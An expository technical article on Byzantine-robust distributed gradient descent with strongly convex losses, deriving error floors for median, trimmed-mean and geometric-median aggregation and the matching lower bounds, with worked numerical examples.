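# Error floors in Byzantine-robust distributed optimisation with strongly convex losses: the share of attackers and the smallest honest cluster

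## Distributed gradient descent with attackers, and where an error floor comes from

Byzantine-robust distributed optimisation is the study of how a group of machines can fit one model together when some of them send wrong messages, by accident or on purpose. The machines may belong to hospitals or companies that cannot pool their records, or be phones whose owners' data stay on the device. The word Byzantine comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send false messages.

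Most methods in the field are versions of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the model's parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For strongly convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped with no flat bottom), the proofs show that the distance to the best model shrinks by a constant factor each round until it stops at some level above zero, called the error floor.

### The server, the machines and the attackers

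A server holds the current model, a vector w of d parameters, and each of m machines holds n data points. In every round the server sends w to all machines. Each machine computes the gradient of the average loss on its own data and returns it. The server combines the m gradients into a vector g and updates the model to w − ηg, where η is the step size. The goal is to find the model w⋆ that minimises F(w), the expected loss over the distribution from which the machines' data are sampled.

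*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a fraction α of the machines is Byzantine. A Byzantine machine, or attacker, may send any message, may know all the data and the algorithm, and may collude with other attackers. The remaining machines are honest and send the true gradients of their own losses. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) allows stronger attackers. They also know the random numbers that the server draws, and a different set of machines may turn Byzantine in each round, up to a fixed number at a time. The attackers do not control the server. A Byzantine machine need not be malicious. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists stalled processes and skewed data among the practical causes, and a guarantee against the worst possible message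 covers those too.

Plain averaging fails against a single attacker. Suppose the model has one parameter and five machines report gradients. Four honest machines send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.0. The attacker wants the server's average to be −10, which would make the step ten times too long and in the wrong direction. It sends −54, because (4 − 54)/5 = −10. To reach any other target U, it would send 5U − 4. Blanchard and colleagues prove the general version: if the server forms any weighted sum of the messages with non-zero weights, one attacker can make that sum equal any vector.

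Some natural repairs also fail. Averaging a random subset of the messages does not help, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the attackers know which subset the server will draw. Choosing the message with the smallest total squared distance to all the others can withstand one attacker but not two. One attacker sends a vector so distant that it moves the centre of all messages far from the honest ones, and the other sends exactly that centre, which the rule then selects. Robust aggregation does work. It combines gradients using a rule whose output a minority of attackers can move only by a bounded amount. The median is an example, and in the five-number case it stays at 1.0.

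Attackers can also do damage without sending values large enough to look like an obvious fault. Yin and colleagues split the MNIST set of handwritten digits among 40 machines. Two of them (5%) computed correct gradients on wrong labels, with each digit y replaced by 9 − y. With plain averaging, the test accuracy of a logistic regression model fell from 88.0% to 76.8%.

### Strong convexity and smoothness

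Two constants describe the shape of the expected loss. F is λ-strongly convex if, for all models w and w′,

F(w′) ≥ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), w′ − w⟩ + (λ/2)‖w′ − w‖²,

and L-smooth if

‖∇F(w) − ∇F(w′)‖ ≤ L‖w − w′‖.

At any point on the graph of a one-dimensional loss, we can draw two parabolas that touch the graph with the same slope, a wide one with curvature λ and a narrow one with curvature L. Strong convexity keeps the graph on or above the wide parabola, and smoothness keeps it on or below the narrow one. So λ is the least curvature and L the greatest. For a quadratic loss, they are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of its matrix, as *Lectures on optimization* (2026) notes, and the ratio L/λ is the condition number.

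Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) show in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* that, for linear regression with squared loss, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix. Inputs with variance 1 in one direction and 4 in another therefore give λ = 1 and L = 4. In logistic regression, the least curvature tends to zero as the parameters grow, so Prasad and colleagues restrict the parameters to a bounded set. The condition applies only to the expected loss, so the loss on a single data point need not be strongly convex.

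### One step with a wrong gradient

With exact gradients and step size 1/L, gradient descent on such a loss converges geometrically, a standard result that *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) states among its first theorems. With attackers the server never has the exact gradient. Let rₜ = ‖wₜ − w⋆‖ be the distance to the best model after t rounds, and let the aggregation error e be a number that the distance between the combined gradient gₜ and the true gradient ∇F(wₜ) never exceeds. The step then splits into two parts:

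wₜ₊₁ − w⋆ = [wₜ − (1/L)∇F(wₜ) − w⋆] − (1/L)[gₜ − ∇F(wₜ)].

The part with gₜ has length at most e/L. The other part is the result of a perfect gradient step, and its squared length is

rₜ² − (2/L)⟨∇F(wₜ), wₜ − w⋆⟩ + (1/L²)‖∇F(wₜ)‖².

An inequality known as coercivity, which Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014) proves for losses of this kind, bounds the inner product from below:

⟨∇F(w), w − w⋆⟩ ≥ (λL/(λ + L))‖w − w⋆‖² + (1/(λ + L))‖∇F(w)‖².

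After substitution, the terms in ‖∇F(wₜ)‖² have the coefficient 1/L² − 2/(L(λ + L)). Since λ ≤ L, that coefficient is never positive, and the terms can go. What remains is (1 − 2λ/(λ + L))rₜ². Taking the square root, with √(1 − 2x) ≤ 1 − x, and adding the e/L from the wrong gradient gives the recursion in the form that Yin and colleagues prove:

rₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − λ/(λ + L)) rₜ + e/L.

Each round multiplies the old distance by a factor below one and adds a fixed amount. Write c for the factor. After t rounds the additions sum to (e/L)(1 + c + c² + … + cᵗ⁻¹), a geometric series that never exceeds (e/L)/(1 − c). Hence

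rₜ ≤ cᵗ r₀ + e(λ + L)/(λL).

The last term is the error floor. It equals e/λ + e/L, and because λ ≤ L it is at most 2e/λ.

The same error bound e must hold in every round, although the machines reuse the same data throughout and the attackers can base each message on everything that has happened so far. The model wₜ therefore depends on the data and on past attacks in ways too complicated to write down. Both Chen and colleagues and Yin and colleagues handle this by bounding the error at all possible models at once. Yin and colleagues prove the bound on a fine grid of models and use smoothness to extend it to the points between. This introduces a logarithmic factor in e.

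### The floor in numbers

Take λ = 1, L = 4, a starting distance r₀ = 1 and an aggregation error e = 0.05. The factor is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, each round adds 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and the floor is 0.0125/0.2 = 0.0625. Applying the recursion round by round gives these bounds on the distance, with a smaller error alongside:

| Rounds | Distance, e = 0.05 | Distance, e = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.370 | 0.349 |
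| 10 | 0.163 | 0.135 |
| 20 | 0.073 | 0.042 |
| 30 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| unlimited | 0.0625 | 0.031 |

For the first ten rounds, the error e matters little because most of the distance is left over from the start. By round 30, e accounts for almost all of the distance. A thousand further rounds would improve the bound by only about 0.001, while halving e halves the floor. Prasad and colleagues therefore advise stopping once the shrinking term falls below the fixed one, which takes a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with r₀/e. After that, the server can lower the bound much further only by reducing e.

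Smaller steps do not remove the floor either. A gradient step of size η multiplies distances by at most the larger of |1 − ηλ| and |1 − ηL|, a fact that *Robustness of accelerated first-order algorithms for strongly convex optimization problems* (2019) uses to study noisy gradient descent. For any step up to 2/(λ + L), that factor is 1 − ηλ, and the floor becomes ηe/(ηλ) = e/λ, which does not depend on η. In the example this is 0.05, a little below the 0.0625 of the recursion. If each gradient instead carries fresh, independent, zero-mean noise of variance s², a step multiplies that noise by η, and for small steps the average squared distance settles at no more than about ηs²/(2λ). This bound shrinks in proportion to η because independent errors partly cancel over many small steps, whereas attackers can push in the same direction every time, so that their errors do not cancel.

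A constant shift in the gradient shows that the floor is not just an artefact of the proof. Let F(w) = λw²/2, so that w⋆ = 0, and suppose the attackers shift the combined gradient by −e in every round. The server then uses λw − e, and descent settles where this is zero, at w = e/λ. The bound 2e/λ is therefore too large by at most a factor of two. Other analyses give looser bounds. Chen and colleagues use a much shorter step, λ/(2L²), and in the numerical example their proof gives a contraction factor of about 0.992 and a floor of about 0.2 for the same e. The floor is proportional to e/λ in all these results, but the constant depends on the proof.

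In practice e often grows with the distance from the best model. Yin and colleagues give the example of a linear regression with inputs of ±1 and label noise of variance σ². The gradient on a single data point there has variance (d − 1)‖w − w⋆‖² + dσ², so gradients are noisier when the model is further from w⋆. If the error is at most e + b·rₜ, the b·rₜ term raises the factor to 1 − λ/(λ + L) + b/L. With b = 0.4 in the running example, the factor rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the floor doubles to 0.125. At b = 0.8 the factor reaches one and the guarantee no longer holds. Prasad and colleagues saw something similar in simulated regressions: convergence slowed as the share of corrupted data rose, and past a certain share the algorithm stayed where it had started.

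### Why the bound on distance needs strong convexity

Strong convexity implies ‖∇F(w)‖ ≥ λ‖w − w⋆‖, so the true gradient is large when the model w is far from the optimum w⋆. Attackers who can shift the combined gradient by at most e can cancel the true gradient only where its length is at most e, and therefore only within e/λ of w⋆.

A flatter loss lets attackers push the model further from the minimum. For F(w) = w⁴/4 the gradient is w³, and a gradient error of up to 0.05 can cancel it anywhere up to |w| = 0.37, more than seven times the distance of 0.05 in the quadratic case with λ = 1. The loss at that point is only 0.005 above its minimum. If the loss is shaped like a rounded V with slope 0.04 on its long sides, the same error can push the model outwards without limit.

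For convex losses without strong convexity, Yin and colleagues accordingly bound the loss, showing that after Lr₀/e rounds F(w) exceeds its minimum by at most 16r₀e(1 + e/(2L)). The guarantee depends on the number of rounds because each round can carry the model e/L further from the minimiser, and the proof relies on that distance at most doubling. For smooth non-convex losses, they show only that some model along the way has a gradient of norm at most √2·e, and that model may be far from any good one.

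The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − F(w⋆)) for some μ > 0, lies between the two. Every strongly convex loss satisfies it with μ = λ, and so do some losses with many minimisers and so no single best model to measure distance from. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, assume it and state their floor as a gap in loss. Loss gaps scale with e²/μ and distances with e/λ, so a floor stated as a loss gap can't be compared with one stated as a distance until one of them is converted.

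### What the aggregation error consists of

Sampling noise causes error even without attackers. A gradient computed from n data points differs from the expected gradient by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and averaging over m honest machines reduces this to 1/√(nm). If the gradient at a single data point has a standard deviation of 1, then with 100 machines holding 100 points each, one machine's gradient is off by about 0.1 and the average by about 0.01. Chen and colleagues give the resulting error in the model as √(d/N), where N = nm is the total number of points, and no method does better in general even when one trusted machine holds all the data. If the machines draw fresh samples in each round, they can average the noise away over time. Ruan and colleagues prove that this removes the noise from the floor when each machine sends a running average of its recent gradients, known as local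 momentum. If each machine reuses the same n points, averaging over rounds doesn't reduce the sampling error because the same error recurs in every round.

Attackers add to this by sending messages that fall within the scatter of the honest gradients. Honest messages differ from one another by about 1/√n, so a robust rule can reject a message that lies much further out, but it cannot distinguish one at the edge of the scatter from an honest message. If a fraction α of the machines all shift their messages by that much in the same direction, the combined gradient moves by about α/√n. Yin and colleagues combine the two contributions as (1/√n)(α + 1/√m). The attackers' part is larger when α exceeds 1/√m, which for 100 machines means more than ten attackers. More data per machine shrinks both parts, but adding machines while the attackers' share stays the same shrinks only the sampling noise.

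Real differences between honest machines are the source of error that more data cannot remove. If hospitals treat different patients, their gradients disagree however many records each one has. The target is then usually the model that minimises F, the average of the honest machines' losses. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, assume that the honest gradients' mean squared distance from their average is at most G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖², where G and B are constants. They show that a robust rule then has an aggregation error e with e² ≤ ν(G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖²), where ν measures the quality of the rule. The B term grows with the gradient, much like an error that grows with distance from the target, while the G term stays constant and sets the floor.

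No rule can bring ν below α/(1 − 2α). When a fifth of the machines are Byzantine, that limit is 1/3, so for G = 0.1 and B = 0 even the best ν guarantees no error smaller than about 0.058. Disagreement among the honest machines makes weaker rules less accurate even when nobody attacks. Ruan and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST across 17 honest machines holding very different mixes of digits, and all four robust rules they tried did noticeably worse than plain averaging. Local momentum made almost no difference. The disagreement is most severe when the honest machines form clusters that need entirely different models, because the average over all of them may then suit none of the clusters.

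## One group of identical honest machines: median and trimmed mean

When every honest machine samples its data from the same distribution, honest gradients differ only by sampling noise, and the floor shrinks towards zero as each machine gets more data. Yin and colleagues derive how fast it shrinks for the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean. They also prove a lower bound, which implies that other rules can't improve much on the floor's dependence on α, n and m.

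### The two rules

For each of the d coordinates, the server has m numbers, one from each machine. The coordinate-wise median is the middle number in sorted order. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean with trimming level β discards the βm largest and the βm smallest numbers and averages the rest. In the example below, four honest machines and one attacker report gradients with two coordinates, so with β = 0.2 the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest number in each coordinate.

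| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest machine A | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Honest machine B | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Honest machine C | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Honest machine D | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Attacker | −50 | 2.3 |
| Average of the honest machines | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Plain mean of all five | −9.12 | 2.06 |
| Median | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.2 | 0.97 | 2.10 |

In coordinate 1, the trimmed mean drops the attacker's −50 but also the honest 1.5, so it is below the honest average. In coordinate 2, the attacker's 2.3 lies inside the honest range and is not trimmed, which raises the result by 0.1. The combined vector may not be any machine's gradient. For example, no machine sent (1.0, 2.0), the vector of medians.

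After combining the gradients, the server takes a step of size 1/L. The recursion for a step with a wrong gradient then applies, so we only need to bound the aggregation error e at every model the algorithm might visit.

### The guarantee for the median

Theorem 1 of Yin and colleagues assumes that F is λ-strongly convex and L-smooth, and that the models lie in a bounded convex set of diameter D. The partial derivatives of the loss at a single data point must not change too quickly as the model moves, and a constant L̂ bounds their combined rate of change. Two further assumptions restrict the noise. At every model in the set, the gradient at a single data point has variance at most V², and each of its coordinates has absolute skewness at most S. The absolute skewness of a random number X with mean μ is

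E|X − μ|³ / (E(X − μ)²)^(3/2).

It is about 1.6 for a Gaussian and larger for distributions with heavy or lopsided tails. Finally, the attacker fraction must satisfy, for some ε > 0,

α + √(d log(1 + nmL̂D) / (m(1 − α))) + 0.4748·S/√n ≤ 1/2 − ε.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 4d/(1 + nmL̂D)ᵈ, the model after T rounds satisfies

‖w_T − w⋆‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(λ + L))ᵀ ‖w₀ − w⋆‖ + (2/λ)Δ,

where Δ is of order

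C_ε V (α/√n + √(d log(nmL̂D)/(nm)) + S/n).

Here Δ bounds the aggregation error. The factor C_ε depends only on ε and is about 4 when ε = 1/6. After roughly ((L + λ)/λ)·log(λ‖w₀ − w⋆‖/(2Δ)) rounds, the distance from the best model is at most 4Δ/λ.

The condition on α is stricter than "fewer than half", and it requires the number of machines to be well above the number of parameters. With α = 0.1, 10,000 machines holding 10,000 points each, and L̂D = 5, the logarithm is about 20. For a model with 100 parameters, the square root is then 0.47, and adding α takes the left side above one half, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

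The skewness term can be just as demanding. For linear regression with inputs of ±1, Yin and colleagues prove that the absolute skewness is at most 480. If S were that large, the condition would require more than 200,000 points on each machine, even with no attackers and unlimited machines. The true value is far smaller near the target. At w = w⋆, each partial derivative is exactly Gaussian, so its absolute skewness is 1.6, and a hundred points per machine reduce the term to 0.08.

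### The guarantee for the trimmed mean

Theorem 4 drops the conditions on variance, skewness and the number of machines, and asks for thinner tails instead. Each partial derivative must be v-sub-exponential, which means roughly that its tails fall at least as fast as those of an exponential distribution with scale v. In the ±1 regression, v = √(σ² + ‖w − w⋆‖²), where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The server must also choose a trimming level with α ≤ β ≤ 1/2 − ε. The distance then obeys the same inequality as for the median, except that the aggregation error is of order

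(vd/ε)(β/√n + 1/√(nm))√log(nmL̂D).

If the server sets β to a constant multiple of α, the two floors are, up to constants, logarithms and powers of d:

- median: α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n
- trimmed mean: α/√n + 1/√(nm)

Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, obtain error floors of the same orders with a method that needs fewer communication rounds. In their algorithm, one honest machine minimises its own loss, corrected using the robustly combined gradient, instead of taking a single gradient step.

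### What each term stands for

The α/√n term is the attackers' bias and the 1/√(nm) term is the honest machines' sampling noise, as in the earlier breakdown of the aggregation error. The median's floor also has a 1/n term, which comes from skewed data and is present even without attackers.

Suppose, for example, a partial derivative at one data point follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and each machine reports an average of n such values. The distribution of these averages is skewed, and its median is about 1 − 1/(3n), which is 0.967 for n = 10 and 0.997 for n = 100. As the number of machines grows, the median of their reports converges to that value instead of the mean of 1, so extra machines don't remove the bias. For a symmetric distribution the bias is zero, but the bound still contains S/n because the proof uses absolute skewness, which is never zero.

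The table gives the size of each term with all constants set to one, in units of the standard deviation of a single data point's gradient.

| n | m | α | α/√n | 1/√(nm) | 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

With 100 points on each of 10,000 machines and 1% attackers, most of the median's error floor comes from skewness, and the floor is several times the trimmed mean's. Yin and colleagues call the median order-optimal only when n is at least of the order of m. The 1/n term from skewness also leaves the order of the floor unchanged whenever α is at least 1/√n, because the attackers' bias is then at least as large.

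### Why trimming works

The proof for the trimmed mean uses the fact that if at most b machines are attackers and the server drops the b largest and b smallest numbers, any remaining attacker's number lies between the smallest and largest honest numbers. An attacker's number that exceeds every honest number is among the b largest, so the server drops it, and the same holds at the lower end.

*Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) turns this into an explicit bound. Let h be the number of honest machines, A the error of their plain average, and U the largest error of any single honest machine. The sum of the m − 2b surviving numbers equals the sum over all honest machines, minus the honest numbers that the server dropped, plus the attackers' numbers that survived. The server dropped at most 2b honest numbers, at most b attackers' numbers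 survived, and each of these is within U of the truth. Hence

error ≤ (h/(m − 2b))·A + (3b/(m − 2b))·U.

The honest average has an error A of about 1/√(nm). The worst honest machine has an error U of about 1/√n times a logarithmic factor, which sub-exponential tails keep small. With b = βm, these errors give the β/√n + 1/√(nm) of Theorem 4.

For 100 machines, ten of them attackers, with 100 points each, b = 10 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, U is about 0.27 and the bound is about 0.11. Raising any one number never lowers the trimmed mean, so the worst upward attack is to send enormous values. The server drops those ten values and the ten lowest honest ones, and the average of the remaining eighty is about 0.021 too high. The constant in the proof is therefore about five times too large in this case.

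### Why the median works

For the median, the proof measures errors first as probabilities and then converts them into distances. Consider one coordinate, and consider the position of the overall median among the honest numbers. Three effects can move that position away from the middle of the distribution from which the honest numbers come:

- The attackers shift it by at most α.
- With only (1 − α)m honest machines, the share of honest numbers below any given point differs from the true probability by about 1/√m.
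- The honest numbers are averages of n data points and so only approximately Gaussian. The Berry–Esseen theorem, which measures how closely an average follows a Gaussian, bounds the difference in probability by 0.4748·S/√n.

The three terms add up to the left side of the condition on α in Theorem 1. Keeping their sum below 1/2 − ε keeps the median out of the tails, where honest numbers are sparse and a small change in probability means a large change in value. Away from the tails, a Gaussian with standard deviation σ/√n has a density of at least √n/(C_ε σ), so a shift in probability moves the value by at most C_ε σ/√n times that shift. The factor 1/√n turns α into α/√n, 1/√m into 1/√(nm) and S/√n into S/n.

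In the example with ten attackers among 100 machines, if the attackers send enormous values, the median moves up until 50 of the 90 honest numbers lie below it. For Gaussian noise, this puts the median 0.14 standard deviations above the centre, an error of 0.014 in the gradient, compared with 0.021 for the trimmed mean. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) explains why in a more general setting. A rule that averages everything except clear outliers lets attackers place their numbers in the tails, where a fraction α of the numbers can move the average by about α√log(1/α) standard deviations. Numbers in the tails affect the median less, because the median depends only on how many numbers lie on each side of it.

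### Why the bound must hold at every model

The arguments above apply to a model fixed before anyone drew the data. The machines reuse their data, so the proof needs a bound that holds at every model at once, which is why it uses the grid mentioned earlier. Yin and colleagues give the grid a spacing of 1/(nmL̂), so it has at most (1 + nmL̂D)ᵈ points. A union bound over these points puts d·log(1 + nmL̂D) under the square root. Between grid points the honest gradients change very little, and neither the median nor the trimmed mean can move by more than the largest change in any honest number, so the extra error is only of order 1/(nm).

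The alternative is to split the data and use a new portion in each round. With 20 rounds, each machine would have n/20 points per round, and its gradient noise would be about 4.5 times as large. Reusing the data instead adds a logarithmic factor to the error bound. *Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) also reuses the data. It proves one bound over a region of sparse models, those with few nonzero parameters, and this bound covers both the reused data and attackers who adapt their messages in every round.

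### No algorithm can remove the attackers' term

The α/√n term reflects a limit that applies to every algorithm. The simplest strongly convex problem is estimating the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian, since the mean minimises the expected squared distance to a data point. The average of a machine's n points contains all the information they give about the mean, and it is Gaussian with standard deviation σ/√n.

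Now compare two possible worlds. In one the true mean is 0, and in the other it is δ. The machines' averages then follow two bell curves of the same width, p₀ and p₁, a distance δ apart. The area by which p₁ rises above p₀ is the total variation distance between them. Suppose that each machine is Byzantine with probability α. In the world with mean 0, the attackers draw their values from the part of p₁ that rises above p₀. In the world with mean δ, they draw from the part of p₀ that rises above p₁. If the total variation distance is α/(1 − α), they have exactly enough machines to fill the gap, and in both worlds the server sees numbers with the density

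(1 − α)·max(p₀, p₁).

No algorithm can tell the two worlds apart, however many machines take part, so its estimate is at least δ/2 from the true mean in one of them. For small α, the two true means are δ ≈ 2.5·ασ/√n apart, so the unavoidable error is proportional to α/√n.

With α = 0.1, n = 100 and σ = 1, δ is 0.028 and the unavoidable error is 0.014. This is exactly the worst shift of the median under the same conditions, so no rule does better than the median for one Gaussian parameter and very many machines. The construction also shows that the breakdown point is α = 1/2, where the ratio α/(1 − α) reaches one, the largest possible total variation distance, and the attackers can make any mean look like any other.

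Attackers are stronger if they can see the data before choosing which machines to take over. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives the argument for corrupted samples, where such attackers can make the data look like an equal mixture of the two distributions whenever their total variation distance is at most 2α. With α = 0.1, the distance can be 0.2 instead of 0.11, which raises the unavoidable error in the example from 0.014 to 0.025.

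Observation 1 of Yin and colleagues combines the attackers' term with ordinary sampling error. For estimating the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian with covariance σ²I, where σ is a constant, any algorithm has, with constant probability, an error of order at least

α/√n + √(d/(nm)).

The √(d/(nm)) part is the error that remains when all nm points are honest.

This lower bound assumes that each machine is Byzantine independently with probability α, whereas Theorems 1 and 4 allow any fixed set of αm attackers. Yin and colleagues discuss in an appendix how to carry the bound over. The two settings are close because the number of random attackers is rarely far from its average. Among 100 machines with α = 0.1, the chance of more than 20 attackers is below one in a thousand. An algorithm that beat the lower bound against every set of 20 attackers would therefore almost always beat it against random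 ones, so the bound also holds for fixed sets, with a smaller constant.

The upper and lower bounds depend on α, n and m in the same way, but differ in their dependence on d. If every coordinate has variance σ², then V = σ√d, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that this puts the floor of Yin and colleagues a factor of √d above the lower bound.

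### Choosing the trimming level

The trimmed mean needs a value for β, and the server usually doesn't know α. If β is too low, the result can be arbitrarily wrong. For example, if the server drops one number at each end and two attackers both send enormous positive values, one of those values stays in the average.

Setting β too high weakens the guarantee, because the bound in Theorem 4 depends on β rather than α. With 5% attackers and β = 0.2, the attackers' part of the floor is four times what it would be at β = 0.05. The factor 1/ε also grows as β approaches one half. Yin and colleagues warn that an overly large β may loosen the bound and worsen performance.

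The accuracy the server loses depends on the shape of the noise. The middle column of the table below shows the largest shift that attackers making up 5% of the machines can cause when honest gradients are Gaussian, in units of one machine's standard deviation. The last column is for an unlimited number of machines with no attackers, where each machine holds a single exponentially distributed value with mean 1.

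| Rule | Worst shift, Gaussian noise, 5% attackers | Error without attackers, skewed data, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.05 | 0.113 | −0.11 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.2 | 0.075 | −0.24 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.4 | 0.067 | −0.30 |
| Median | 0.066 | −0.31 |

With Gaussian noise, heavier trimming makes the worst attack weaker, although the bound in Theorem 4 gets worse. The rule then uses fewer numbers, so it loses a moderate amount of the benefit of averaging. With skewed data and few points per machine, trimming cuts off more of the long tail than of the short one, and the error grows with β even when nobody attacks. As the number of points per machine grows, the honest averages become more symmetric and this bias fades much as the median's does. Overestimating α therefore adds little error when n is large, but much more when n is small and the data are skewed.

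The median has no trimming level to choose. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026) finds the same contrast in linear models where only s of the d parameters are nonzero. Its error floor contains β√(s log d/n) for the trimmed mean, and α√(s/n) plus a skewness-like √s/n for the median. The paper still lists the unknown α as an open practical problem, because nobody can set the trimming level in advance without some way of adapting it.

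### The experiments of 2018

Yin and colleagues tested both rules in the MNIST experiment with 40 machines, two of which trained on flipped labels. Multi-class logistic regression reached these test accuracies:

| Attackers | Rule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | plain mean | 88.0% |
| 5% | plain mean | 76.8% |
| 5% | median | 87.2% |
| 5% | trimmed mean, β = 0.05 | 86.9% |

Both robust rules recovered all but about one percentage point of the lost accuracy. They also helped with a convolutional neural network trained on ten machines, one of them Byzantine, where each machine used a tenth of its data per round. Accuracy was 94.3% without the attack. Under attack, it was 77.3% with the plain mean, 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean. The network's loss is not convex, so the theorems for strongly convex losses do not apply to it.

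These experiments show that the rules resist one mild attack, but they do not measure the error floor. They report test accuracy, not distance from the best model, and two attackers could probably do more damage than label flipping does. The logistic regression also does not meet the conditions of Theorem 1. With 784 pixels and ten digits, the model has at least 7,840 parameters, nearly 200 for each machine, and the condition on α fails by a wide margin. The median worked well anyway, which suggests that the proof needs the condition more than the rule does.

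Yin and colleagues also study a method that needs only one round of communication. Each machine sends a model fitted to its own data, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of these models. For quadratic losses, Yin and colleagues prove a floor of the same order as for gradient descent with the median, α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n. In an experiment on MNIST with ten machines, one of which trained on random labels, the median raised accuracy from 83.7% to 89.0%, compared with 91.8% without the attack.

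Later simulations did measure distance to the true parameters. Zhou and colleagues generated 18,000 data points from a logistic model with 100 features, divided them among 20, 40 or 60 machines, and made a fifth of the machines Byzantine. Their algorithm had almost converged after two rounds with the median or the trimmed mean, but did not converge with the plain mean. One attack in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) replaces a machine's gradient with −5 times its true value. With 10% or 20% attackers, the error under the median and the trimmed mean falls quickly and then levels off, and the gap to a fit on the pooled data is larger than in the cleaner runs.

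## Heavy tails and many parameters: when the floor grows with the square root of the attacker fraction

Yin and colleagues prove floors that grow in proportion to α. Other papers prove floors that grow with √α, which is much worse when attackers are few. At α = 0.01, √α is ten times as large as α. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about the tails of the gradient distribution. Yin and colleagues assume bounded skewness for the median and sub-exponential tails for the trimmed mean. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that the gradient at a single data point has variance at most σ² in every direction. Attackers can do more damage under this weaker assumption, and no algorithm can avoid a floor of order √(α/n).

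### A shift hidden in the tail

Suppose each machine holds one number and a tenth of the machines are Byzantine. In world A every honest number is 0. In world B an honest number is 3.18 with probability 1/9 and 0 otherwise, which gives it variance 1 and mean 0.354. The attackers send 3.18 in world A and 0 in world B. In both worlds about 10% of the messages are 3.18 and the rest are 0, so the server cannot tell the worlds apart, and in one of them its estimate is wrong by at least 0.177, half the distance between the two means. For a general attacker fraction α, the means are √(α/(1 − 2α)) apart, or about √α when α is small.

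Averaging n points per machine does not remove the problem, because a bad distribution exists for every n. Zhu and colleagues make the large value so rare that only about a fraction α of the machines hold one. If the large value has probability α/n at each data point, it can be about √(n/α) with a variance of 1, and the mean is then about √(α/n). The table compares the unavoidable error for these data and for Gaussian data, with σ = 1, 100 points per machine and very many machines.

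| Attacker fraction | Gaussian data | Data with a rare large value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.0050 |
| 0.001 | 0.00013 | 0.0016 |

With 10% attackers the tails hardly matter. With 0.1% they make the unavoidable error about twelve times as large.

The √(α/n) bound is consistent with the α/√n floor because it is for the worst distribution at each n, whereas α/√n is for distributions whose skewness or tails stay under control as n grows. In the example with α = 0.1 and n = 100, the data have an absolute skewness of about 29. The skewness term in the median's condition, 0.4748·S/√n, is then 1.4, but it must be below 1/2 for the theorem to apply. With the same distribution and 100,000 points per machine, the term falls to 0.04, the machines' averages become nearly Gaussian, and the median again reaches a floor of order α/√n.

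The full lower bound of Zhu and colleagues adds ordinary sampling error. For any algorithm there is a strongly convex problem with gradient variance at most σ² in every direction on which the error is, with constant probability, at least of order

σ√(α/n + d/(mn)).

The proof uses squared loss, where a machine's gradient reveals only the average of its data, so further rounds of communication give the server no new information.

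### Batches and the geometric median

Chen and colleagues had already proved a √α floor in 2017, for a different reason. Their server divides the machines into k batches, averages the gradients within each batch, and takes the geometric median of the averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. If all but a fraction a of the averages lie within distance r of the true gradient, the geometric median lies within 2(1 − a)/(1 − 2a) times r of it. That factor is 3 for a = 0.25 and 6 for a = 0.4, and grows without limit as a approaches one half.

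One attacker can spoil a whole batch, so k must be more than twice the number of attackers. Each batch average uses nm/k data points and has an error of about √(dk/(nm)). Setting k slightly above 2αm turns this into √(αd/n). Without attackers, k = 1 gives the usual √(d/(nm)). The floor is therefore of order

√d·(√α/√n + 1/√(nm)).

If ten of 100 machines are attackers, 20 batches are too few, because the attackers can spoil half of them. With 25 batches of four machines, they can spoil at most 40%. Thirteen attackers could spoil 13 of the 25 batches and, by making those 13 averages equal, put the geometric median anywhere they chose. With 100 batches of one machine each, the rule withstands up to 49 attackers, but each batch average is twice as noisy as with 25.

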